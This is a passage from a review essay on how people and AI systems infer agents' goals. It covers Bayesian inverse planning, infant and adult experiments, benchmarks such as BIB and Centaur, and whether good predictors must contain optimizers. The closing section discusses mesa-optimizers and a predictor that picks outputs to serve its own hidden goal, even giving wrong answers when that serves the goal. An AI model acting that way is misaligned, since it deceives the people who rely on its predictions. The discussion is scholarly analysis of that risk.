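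People may also avoid an action because of who else is there. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Alicia Chen and colleagues model this by adding discomfort to physical effort. Two people who bite from the same burrito don't have to find a knife, but the more formal their relationship, the more awkward this is. In six experiments with 1,554 people, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the average changes in people's judgments. Without discomfort, the model predicted that judgments of how much the pair wanted the food would barely change with their relationship. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues added a rule that gives some alternative actions extra weight, and this rule accounts for part of the model's fit to judgments about relationships and surroundings.

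### Agents who plan in bursts

In the maze models, a bad move is a random slip by an agent that has already calculated the best plan. People also go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled this with a puzzle in which an agent wants one of three coloured gems. Locked doors block the way to some of the gems, and each key works only once, so an agent that wastes a key can permanently lose access to the gem it wants.

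The agent starts by drawing a random budget, which is the number of situations it will consider before it moves. Medium budgets are the most likely. It then searches forward from where it stands, favouring situations with a low estimated total cost:

f(s) = cost of reaching s + estimated cost from s to the goal

The search is noisy, so the agent sometimes explores a worse option. When the budget runs out, it follows the path to the last situation it selected and then plans again. It also replans if something unexpected happens. Its estimate of the remaining effort ignores locked doors, so it may head straight for a gem and find out too late that it needed another key.

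The observer in this model uses an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search:

1. Draw a set of hypotheses, each with a possible goal and an empty plan.
2. When the agent moves, check whether each hypothesis already includes a plan for this moment. If it doesn't, run the agent's planner for one more burst.
3. Raise or lower the weight of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted what the agent did.
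4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weak ones.
5. Vary the copies, either by trying another goal near the agent's present position or by planning again from the point where the predicted and actual paths part.

The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by hypotheses with that goal. This observer comes closer to reproducing the agent's reasoning than the maze models do, because its planner stops and restarts at roughly the same points as the agent's.

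In a pilot study, eight people watched ten films of the puzzle, six of which showed a poor or failed plan. The algorithm's inferences correlated with the viewers' at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model that assumed an agent plans fully but slips at random. In one film the agent turned back to fetch a second key, which it needed only for the blue gem. The random-slip model still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because an agent that slips at random may well undo its steps.

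*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested a broader version with more people. The modeled agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a plan, or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. In the gem puzzle, the model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 people. In a second task, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and the correlation was 0.86.

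The films in which the agent makes a mistake are the most informative. In one, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors to the red gem, without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck. As soon as it opened the first door, people concluded that it wanted the red gem, although it could no longer get there. The random-slip model's estimate shifted toward the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. In the spelling task, the agent stacked "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People recognised the misspelling, while the random-slip model gave more weight to "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from "paer" than "pear" does.

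The fuller model did slightly worse than models with only random slips when the agent merely took a few false steps in the gem puzzle. In the spelling task, the random-slip model also did well on short-sighted plans, perhaps because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, and a planning error that small looks much like a slip.

### What a good fit shows

Shah and colleagues' model of embodied plans correlated at 0.88 with people's inferences about goals and first actions, at 0.93 with judgments of whether someone had used one hand or two to rearrange blocks, and at 0.91 with ratings of how hard platforms would be to cross.

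Shah's team had to build the agent model by hand. In the 2025 system by Ying and colleagues, a language model reads a verbal description of the task and writes the agent model, including the possible goals, beliefs and costs. An inverse planner then does the inference. An earlier system, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), used a similar planner to infer goals from verbal descriptions. The table shows how well three methods matched people's judgments. In the middle column, the language model made the inferences from the same agent model, without the inverse planner. The last column shows o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that much stronger systems have since replaced.

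| What people judged | Inverse planner | Language model with the same agent model | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student believed | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| What the student wanted | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Value of the astronaut's packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Cost of the astronaut's terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Which gem, if each key works once | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Which gem, if keys work repeatedly | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
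| Which gem, if keys open another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |

The middle column shows that even with a good description of the agent, some procedure has to work out what follows from it. But in two rows o3 matched people about as well as the inverse planner did, without being given a planner. When Ying and colleagues asked o3 to justify its answers, they found factual mistakes and illogical statements even where its ratings were similar to people's. Very different procedures can evidently produce similar ratings.

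So a high correlation is much better evidence of which answers people give than of how they reach them. Shah and colleagues accept this limit. They present their model as an account of the problem people solve, and allow that the mind may approximate the answers with a collection of smaller models. The model also predicted response times, including in the experiment on one or two hands (r = −0.59), which comes closer to evidence of process. But the researchers predicted those times from the model's final probabilities, not from how long its planner searched, so any procedure for which the same choices are difficult would predict the same delays.

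### Cheaper ways to infer a goal

The amount of computation required is another reason to doubt that people do the full calculation. An exact inverse planner needs a good plan for every goal the agent might have, including the many that the planner will soon rule out. The gem puzzle has about 100,000 possible situations. A standard model that tried to work out the best action in all of them spent 3,326 seconds preparing and still did no better than chance, while the burst planner needed 3.3 seconds. A computer-security puzzle in the same study has about 10³⁰ possible situations.

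Planning in bursts reduces the computation needed to consider each goal, but there may be many goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list of five words from the spelling task, so the agent could be spelling any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed. Nine to eleven blocks can make as many as 800 words. At up to 100 search steps per goal, an exact observer needs up to 80,000 steps for each action it watches.

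Their alternative uses surface cues to suggest a few goals and uses the planner only to check them. Someone who sees a boiling kettle thinks of tea, and someone who sees "ink" on the table may think of "pink". The model uses letter statistics to complete partial words, which takes almost no time. The planner then checks whether an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did. If the agent now puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to take the T off again. A version that keeps two hypotheses and adds two new ones at each action needs at most 2,200 search steps at the tenth action, most of them to check the new words against the earlier moves.

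A third route is to skip planning altogether. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) calculated exact answers for many simulated agents and trained a neural network to reproduce them. In a single pass, the network infers how far ahead an agent plans, without doing any planning itself. A person might likewise learn from long experience that someone who picks up keys is about to leave. Dubey and colleagues tested only simulated agents, so their work shows that such a shortcut is possible, not that people use it. The gaze model CAPRI², which learned to look ahead of a reaching hand without a planner for reaching, suggests that a similar shortcut is possible for infants.

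### When adults plan and when they take a shortcut

The open-ended spelling task also tested which of these methods people use. One hundred people typed as many guesses as they liked, and could add or delete guesses as the tower grew. In some films, people could find the answer by completing the latest partial word, but in others the obvious completion would have made the agent's last move senseless. People did considerably better on those other films than a model that used letter cues alone, so they seem to have checked their guesses against what a sensible agent would do.

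A third kind of film began with moves that suggested the wrong word. People kept guessing words such as "atom" and "custom" after the evidence favored other words, a mistake that exact inference should avoid. The combined model made the same mistake. This is better evidence of how people make the inference than a correlation is, because the mistake comes from having considered only a few words.

Across all the films, though, the combined model's advantage was small. Zhi-Xuan's team measured the overlap between people's guesses and each model's on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined model scored 0.33 to 0.36, with the closest match from a version with two hypotheses. Exact inference scored 0.31, and letter cues alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. The researchers also left out 139 of the 800 responses because the participant had added guesses but never deleted one. They took this as a failure to follow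 instructions, but excluding these responses also removed the ones that look least like people checking their guesses.

People can also decide whether another person is worth interpreting. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), 222 people played a treasure hunt in which they needed an amulet held by a wizard. Another player knew which wizard had it, but they did not. At each turn they could pay a little to watch that player take one step, or pay more to move themselves. The paper's model infers the other player's goal, estimates what that player's next steps would reveal, and compares this with the cost of searching alone. It predicted how long people watched well (0.83), while models that did not infer goals fitted poorly.

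On one map people watched for 2.9 steps on average, by which time the other player had turned toward the right wizard. With two more wizards on the map, they watched for 7.0 steps. When the wizards stood close by and the other player was far away, most people didn't watch at all. A fixed rule, such as always watching until the other player reaches a wizard, can't explain these differences, but a more flexible shortcut might. Someone who stops watching once the player's path points to a single wizard would often stop at the same moment without planning anything, and the researchers didn't test that rule.

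In both tasks, participants could take their time between moves. A driver who must immediately guess whether a pedestrian will step into the road has less time to check that guess and may rely more on learned cues.

### Odd goals, false beliefs and poor plans

Each addition to the maze model gives an observer another way to explain an odd action. When the man in the kitchen opens an empty biscuit tin, he may want the tin, he may believe it has biscuits in it, or he may have grabbed the nearest tin without thinking. The observer faces the identification problem, because behaviour alone often doesn't determine which combination of goal, belief and planning produced it.

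Further actions can help distinguish a slip from forgetting. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves the house and turns back for her keys. If she turns back after one step, the step may have been a slip, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, she probably forgot the keys. Suppose that she takes an accidental step 5% of the time and forgets her keys on 2% of her trips. After one step, a slip is 2.5 times as likely as forgetting. After two steps, forgetting is eight times as likely as two slips in a row, which have a probability of only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

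People may settle such questions without noticing. Alanqary's team asked some participants in the spelling task whether the agent had made a mistake. Participants spotted 70% of the films with a mistake, but when the mistake was an action slip, they correctly identified it as a slip only 20% of the time. They still inferred the goal well.

Knowing one cause also changes what an action reveals about the others. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, sharing a burrito was weaker evidence of a close relationship when the pair badly wanted the food or would have had trouble finding a knife. Sometimes the setting makes the causes impossible to tell apart. Dubey's agents search a branching tree for rewards. In a tree with two levels, an agent that looks three steps ahead sees no more than one that looks two steps ahead. A deeper tree can reveal the difference, but no single tree was best for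 every question the researchers asked.

More observations won't help an observer who is free to invent goals, because any sequence of actions is perfectly efficient for an agent that wanted to perform that exact sequence. For example, the agent stuck behind the second door might have enjoyed opening doors. Participants didn't have to consider this because the experimenters had told them the agent wanted one of three gems.

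## Tests of AI systems trained to predict behaviour

Researchers built a planner into the models of adult judgment, but other AI systems learn to predict agents from examples, without a built-in assumption that agents act efficiently. Researchers can test these systems much as they tested infants, by removing an obstacle and checking whether the system predicts that the agent will take the new direct route or repeat the old detour.

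A system that predicts well may match what people do or what they expect others to do, and the two can differ. For example, people expect others to take a newly opened shortcut, but often miss shortcuts themselves once they are used to a route. Because a system could produce either kind of match from learned patterns alone, researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out whether it contains a planner.

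### Efficient paths in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned several infant experiments into a test for AI systems. The test uses films of simple shapes moving around a grid seen from above. Eight films show how an agent behaves, and a ninth ends in either an expected or an unexpected way. In the efficiency task, the agent goes round a barrier to reach an object. The barrier then disappears or moves, and the agent takes either an efficient path or its old one.

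Before the test, the researchers trained neural networks on up to 28,000 other episodes, in which computer-generated agents always behaved as expected. One network learned to predict the next frame of the film, and others learned to predict the agent's next move. The researchers used a network's largest prediction error during a film as the measure of surprise, and scored the network as correct if this error was larger for the unexpected film. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the 2021 results for the network that predicted frames.

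| What the network had to expect | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| An efficient path after the barrier disappears or moves | 99.2 |
| Efficiency only from agents that have been efficient before | 50.1 |
| The same object as before, not the same place | 47.6 |
| Different preferences from different agents | 50.3 |
| A different object if the preferred one is walled off | 74.0 |
| A trip to fetch a key if a locked barrier surrounds the object | 62.9 |

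The network did more than repeat familiar paths. But its training data showed thousands of agents going efficiently round barriers in many positions, so it could have learned what such paths look like without computing which one takes the least effort. Infants who have watched many people walk round furniture could have learned in the same way.

The network was much worse at inferring what an agent wanted. It predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object in about 70% of trials, whatever the agent had chosen before. One of the networks that predicted moves scored only 26.3% on this task because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place as before, which is also where infants often look.

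The benchmark counts it as a mistake to expect efficiency from an agent that has been wasting effort. Infants may make this mistake too. Six-month-olds who had watched a ball make pointless jumps still expected an efficient jump once there was a barrier to clear. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, tested 11-month-olds on the benchmark and found that they expected efficient action by default. The infants also expected agents to pursue objects rather than places, and the networks differed from them most clearly on this point.

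*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a program with a built-in planner that was nearly perfectly accurate on most of the tasks. The program uses the first eight films to estimate what each agent prefers and how efficiently it moves, then judges the ninth film by inverse planning. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) describes a network without a built-in planner that improved on earlier networks in three of the five tasks. It was better at telling efficient agents from wasteful ones and at tracking which agent preferred what. Some of the failures in 2021 were therefore due to the particular networks tested rather than to learning from examples.

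### Newer tests of goals and constraints

Language models come to such tests with much broader experience, having learned from vast amounts of text. In 2025, Ying and colleagues gave o3 the gem puzzles, in which every film with an unusual rule about keys was paired with one where the player made the same moves under the ordinary rule. A system that only linked movements to gems would give the same answer for both films. But o3 agreed with people about as well when keys opened doors of a different colour as it did under the ordinary rule, though less well when a key could open several doors. It could therefore often account for a new constraint. These scores measure agreement with people's inferences about an agent, not with people's own actions.

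Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, used films of a simulated person searching a flat for household objects. Half of the 600 questions concern her goal and half her beliefs. People answered 93.0% of a sample correctly, and the researchers' best system scored 81.3%. The system used inverse planning, but with a language model instead of the usual planner to estimate how likely her next action was under each possible goal and belief. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 69.4% in this role without special training. To improve it, the researchers used the answers of a smaller model that they had trained on 1,000 simulated films.

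This system shows that inverse planning can work using learned estimates of what an agent would do instead of a search for the best action. Its training films were again computer-generated, and much stronger language models have appeared since.

### Language models that expect people to be rational

Suppose someone can take a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a person who maximises expected value would accept it, but many people prefer the $5. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked language models to predict what people would do when faced with 9,831 choices between gambles. At least 15 people had made each choice in an earlier study.

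Researchers also tested whether language models interpret choices as people do. In an experiment by Jern and colleagues, people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Someone who takes one sweet instead of two others probably likes it a lot, but taking the only option reveals little about what a person likes. Another version replaced the sweets with electric shocks, which reverses some of the reasoning, since giving up two shocks for one is no sacrifice. The language models compared the choices in pairs, and the researchers combined the answers into a ranking.

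The table gives the correlations for models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The experiments took place in 2024.

| Comparison | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted gambles and people's choices | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Predicted gambles and highest expected value | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Inferences about sweets and people's inferences | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
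| Inferences about shocks and people's inferences | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with those that maximised expected value. GPT-4o therefore predicted much more rational choices than people made, but it interpreted choices almost exactly as people do. The two results are compatible because people also overestimate one another's rationality.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is somewhat misleading because, with written reasoning, the models gave a single all-or-nothing prediction for each gamble, while the human figure was the proportion of people who chose it. If 55% of people choose the option with the higher expected value in one problem and 90% do in another, the majority favours that option both times, but the varying proportions cannot correlate perfectly with all-or-nothing predictions. The models still overestimated people's rationality,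 since their predictions followed expected value much more closely than they followed people's choices.

GPT-4-Turbo also made errors when it predicted choices without reasoning first. These predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.60 and were best described as sometimes following expected value and sometimes ignoring the probabilities. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational behaviour than it predicted for people. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions became less rational and came closer to what people had actually chosen.

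Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, so their first experiment cannot show whether the models predicted as much rationality as people would have. The results with shocks suggest that the models had also learned something about human judgment beyond a rule of rationality. GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's (0.87) than to those of the two leading rational models (0.68 and 0.74).

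### Whether newer models make the same assumption

A guessing game tests this assumption in some newer models. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0, but a player who reasons much further than the others guesses too low and loses.

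*Strategizing with AI* (2025) compared how language models played the game with how people had played it in earlier experiments. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025, among the models in the published version. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost because they expected their opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists, to be more logical than they were.

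Other recent experiments measure models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models' choices came closer to expected-utility theory when they reasoned before answering. Without explicit instructions, they usually maximised their expected gains. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a formula that includes a counterpart of β, the determinism parameter, to the choices of newer models and of people. People chose fairly consistently between possible gains but almost at random between possible losses, while Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash were several times more consistent with losses than with gains. A model that predicted people's choices from its own would get such cases wrong, but these experiments do not show that models do this.

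The trend depends on the kind of task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs.

A much larger comparison suggests that how companies train chatbots is part of the problem. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then use further training, called post-training, to turn it into a useful assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. It measured the probability each model assigned to what a participant did.

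The base model did better than the assistant in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but the assistants' disadvantage grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These differences are small, and they were largest in experiments on reasoning and language. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites what a base model has learned about human shortcuts and biases. The assistants' greater certainty does not fully explain the difference, because their most likely answer also matched the human one less often. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality or education did not help either.

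In this comparison, assistants of the kind Liu and colleagues tested matched people's behaviour less well than the base models they were built from. The comparison does not measure how rational the models expect people to be, and psychologists' experiments cover much besides rationality.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B directly on people's choices and called the result Centaur. The training data, Psych-101, contain more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. Centaur learned only from its errors in predicting people's responses, not from errors in predicting the instructions.

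The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Centaur averaged 0.44, which means a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. Llama averaged 0.58 (56%) and psychologists' specialised models averaged 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

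Centaur also predicted people's choices well when the experiments were changed. Psych-101 includes a game in which players choose spaceships to search planets for treasure. In a version with magic carpets instead, Centaur gave people's choices a typical probability of 60%, compared with 54% for a specialised model. In a game with three slot machines instead of two, the figures were 66% and 38%, and random guessing would give 33%. The specialised model had learned from the two-machine game, so this comparison favours a system with broader training. Centaur also improved on Llama in a test of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

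The spaceship game can distinguish planning from habit. Each ship usually flies to a particular planet, but occasionally goes to the other one. If an unusual trip leads to treasure, a player who plans will switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet, while a player who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose the same ship again. Some people plan, some repeat rewarded choices, and many mix the two. When Centaur played by itself, its runs varied in the same way. It can therefore produce choices that look planned, but we can't tell from those choices whether it plans.

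In another game, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but artificial players only 35% of the time, which shows that it had learned about people rather than agents in general.

### Objections to Centaur

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a model can predict a person's next choice well without being able to behave like that person. For example, if a slot machine pays out often for 50 rounds and then rarely, people stick with it until they notice the change, then switch to another. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right in most rounds, because it sees each of the person's choices before predicting the next, but it will never switch machines when it plays on its own.

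Centaur had some of this problem. It predicted choices in such a game better than Llama, but switched less clearly when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning program, not from people, so the result is better evidence about Centaur's own play than about how well it predicts humans. In a second game, which did use human data, people explored more when they had more rounds left, but Centaur did not. By contrast, Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same game. Centaur also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

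Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks on which Centaur did especially well. Centaur still predicted people's responses better than the specialised models did, and on two of the tasks it did so even when given only the sequence of keys that people had pressed. Evidently, a good deal of Centaur's success can come from regularities in a person's earlier responses.

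Liu and Ding's other test is less convincing. They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, and Centaur continued to predict other keys. They conclude that it does not understand instructions. But the transcript still showed a person who was not always pressing J, so a good predictor of that person should also predict other keys. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions, so it makes some use of them.

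Evidence of how well Centaur handles new tasks is mixed. Binz and colleagues (2026) reported that it improved on its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training data. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that Centaur performed near chance, and no better than comparable Llama models, in a game where people have to gather evidence before choosing. According to O'Grady (2025), critics complain that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and respond at superhuman speed.

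*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur would model almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not a mind had produced the data, and so is a model of behaviour without cognition. This is a fair objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but not to its predictions. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which trained smaller models on Psych-101, adds that nobody knows how well such models would predict people's behaviour in conditions more extreme than those in the training experiments.

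The newest system of this kind is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They trained it on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments, and filled gaps in the data with artificial respondents. In November 2026 they reported that its average accuracy in predicting individuals across 29 areas of behaviour was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. It was also much better at estimating how strongly an experiment would affect people, which general-purpose models tend to exaggerate because the people they simulate are too alike. Chiron was tested mostly on answers to questions, so its scores are little evidence of whether it could predict physical actions, such as the path a person takes round a chair.

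### Goals and look-ahead inside networks

Researchers can look for a planner inside a network by recording its internal activity, then altering parts of that activity to see whether the output changes.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). They found eleven internal channels that track where the cheese is, and could partly control where the mouse went by altering them. The network had learned from rewards, not from human behaviour, and had not been trained to predict another agent. The channels represent a goal, but this does not show that the network compares possible routes.

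Chess provides better evidence of look-ahead. Like most strong chess programs, Leela Chess Zero searches through possible continuations, but it also contains a network that suggests a move without any search. The network learned to predict which moves the program's search would favour, using games the program played against itself and no human games. Its training data were therefore the behaviour of an optimizer. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined this network on puzzles that require thinking ahead.

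They found that activity at the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. Some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network had found the right line of play, a simple decoder that read its activity could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The interventions show that the network uses this information, which the decoder alone could not show. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, and of more than one line of play, though this varied greatly with the position.

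Evidence from language models is weaker. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* recorded the activity of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained on text and reasoning problems, during an evidence-gathering game. In one example, the model's activity moved toward the correct option when it reasoned at length, but not when it reasoned briefly. The study did not intervene on this activity, so it does not show whether the activity caused the choice. The model was also making its own choices rather than predicting a person's.

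Networks trained on human chess games are closer to one person predicting another. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model to continue written records of human games. It learned to track the board and estimate the players' skill from the moves alone. Knowing a player's skill helps to predict their mistakes, but the experiments did not test for look-ahead.

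In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained networks called Maia on human chess games at different skill levels. Maia predicted about half of people's moves, more than the strongest chess programs did. Its design resembles that of the chess program Leela, but the researchers left out the search through future moves because they found that it made the predictions worse.

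## Whether predicting an agent requires an optimizer

The chess networks give mixed evidence on whether a good predictor has to plan. Some AI safety researchers argue more generally that a system trained to predict people well enough must come to simulate goal-directed thinkers or become an optimizer itself. If they are right, a company that set out to build only a predictor could end up with a system that pursues goals.

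### Three versions of the claim

In a short passage on modelling humans, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that a system that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimization, because people often act as optimizers. It adds that a system that can do this can probably use the same machinery to do its own optimization. The paper also suggests that, to predict people, the system might even have to weigh choices as they do, with "internal motives for making one decision over another".

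Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a way to do so. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for network parameters that score well. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer.

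In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022) argues that a language model whose predictions kept improving would eventually have to learn every pattern in human writing, including goal-directed optimization. But janus distinguishes the network from the characters it produces. The network is a simulator, which determines what comes next in a text much as the laws of physics determine what happens next in the world. The characters may make plans and have goals. One network can write both the hero and the villain of a scene, and both disappear when the scene ends, so neither character's goal is the network's own.

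Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees that such systems are simulators. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he argues that predicting someone's words can be harder than producing them. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a reader predicting the primes from the product has to factorise it, which is much harder. Similarly, an actress who plays a friend's slips of the tongue has to know which slips the friend would make, but she needn't be prone to them herself. Since predicting people is a different task from being a person, Yudkowsky would be surprised if a system trained to predict people came to think as they do.

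These arguments support different conclusions about how a good predictor works. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that we can infer little about what a system with limited computing power will learn from how hard perfect prediction is. Such a system might learn to think as people do, or to produce the same words in a very different way. Another commenter accepts that prediction is possible without simulation, but thinks that the more a prediction reveals about its subject, the more the predictor's workings must resemble a simulation.

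Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives an example of predicting what a person does without going through the person's steps. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Someone typing the text would start a new line when the next word didn't fit. Claude instead represents the number of characters so far as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and compares numbers by rotating such curves. However, a line break is much simpler to predict than a person's plan.

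### Four things a predictor might contain

Part of the disagreement comes from using "simulate" and "optimize" to mean several different things. A system that correctly predicts that the man in the kitchen will walk round the chair could contain one or more of the following.

| What the system contains | How it predicts his path | Where it is likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A stored response | It learned what people did in similar kitchens | In a kitchen unlike those it has seen |
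| A planner run on his goal | It works out a good way to the fridge | When he is tired or distracted |
| A copy of his reasoning | It goes through the steps he goes through | When the copy is inaccurate |
| A goal of its own that steers its outputs | It gives the answer that serves its goal | When a wrong answer would serve that goal better |

A planner doesn't have to be an optimizer. The rule "go round the nearer end of whatever is in the way" takes a goal and constraints and returns a sensible action without searching through options. So a predictor could use the man's goal to predict his path without containing an optimizer. A copy of his reasoning contains one only if he was searching for the best route himself. He may not have been searching if he walked round the chair out of habit.

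A predictor can also contain an optimizer without pursuing the optimizer's goal. Suppose the woman in the doorway does search for the best route to the fridge. She predicts the route she finds because she thinks the man will take it, and she may have no wish to go to the fridge herself. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system that chooses its outputs to serve an objective. Finding a search process inside a predictor would be evidence that it is such a system, but someone would still have to show what the search was for.

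### Predicting the outcome and predicting the moves

Research on people provides strong evidence that an observer can predict an agent's actions without copying its reasoning. Infants form expectations about balls and boxes whose movements they could not make, and people born without arms can anticipate a reach. Adults' judgments about a dot in a maze fit a model that calculates the effort every route would take, whether or not a person walking through the maze would think that way. So for simple actions, an observer can use the goal and the constraints to predict what a competent agent will do.

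An observer can often predict that an agent will reach a goal without working out how. In Dennett's story of the overheard telephone call, the human listener predicts the car's arrival without knowing its route. Suppose the driver has to pass ten junctions and has two equally good ways to go at each. The listener could be 95% sure that he will get home, but she cannot give any one route a probability much above 1 in 1,000 (0.95 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0009). To predict his arrival, she needs to know only where he is going, that he can drive, and that some route is open.

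This works only if the observer can tell that the goal is achievable. In the puzzle with coloured gems and locked doors, an agent that wasted a key could lose its chance of getting the gem it wanted. An observer who expected the agent to succeed because it was competent would then be wrong. To predict the failure, she would have to check whether any sequence of moves still led to the gem, which is a planning problem. Knowing the goals of two chess players doesn't help her predict the winner either, because both want to win.

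Language models can't rely on predicting outcomes alone. Their initial training scores them on each successive word, and janus notes that this objective concerns only the immediate prediction. A model might predict with confidence that a character will get home and still have to assign probabilities to "left" and "right" as the next word. If both roads are equally good, its best prediction gives each word the same probability. If the road to the left is closed, a model that doesn't account for the closure will put half its probability on a turn the character won't take. People's success at forecasting outcomes is therefore weak evidence about how much planning a next-word predictor needs.

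### When the predictor has to work out the best action

A system can't rely on a stored response in a situation that differs in some important way from everything it has seen. It has to work out an action from the goal and constraints, so it needs a planner of some kind. This argument is the strongest support that research on human prediction gives the claim that predicting an agent requires an optimizer. For example, infants who expect a straight path after an obstacle disappears have evidently used more than their memory of the agent's earlier path.

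Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce a planner that searches. The first is that search can be a compact solution. A list of every turn through a complicated maze takes a lot of space, while a general procedure for solving mazes can be short. Training that favours simple solutions might therefore produce the general procedure, even if the system had only ever seen one maze.

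The other reason is variety, which they illustrate with a formula. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the set of remaining options in half. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the system will face N situations that each need a completely different response. Building a system that does x bits of search in every situation uses up f(x) of the training bits. Training spends the rest on preparing responses in advance and has to divide them among the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

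(P − f(x)) / N + x

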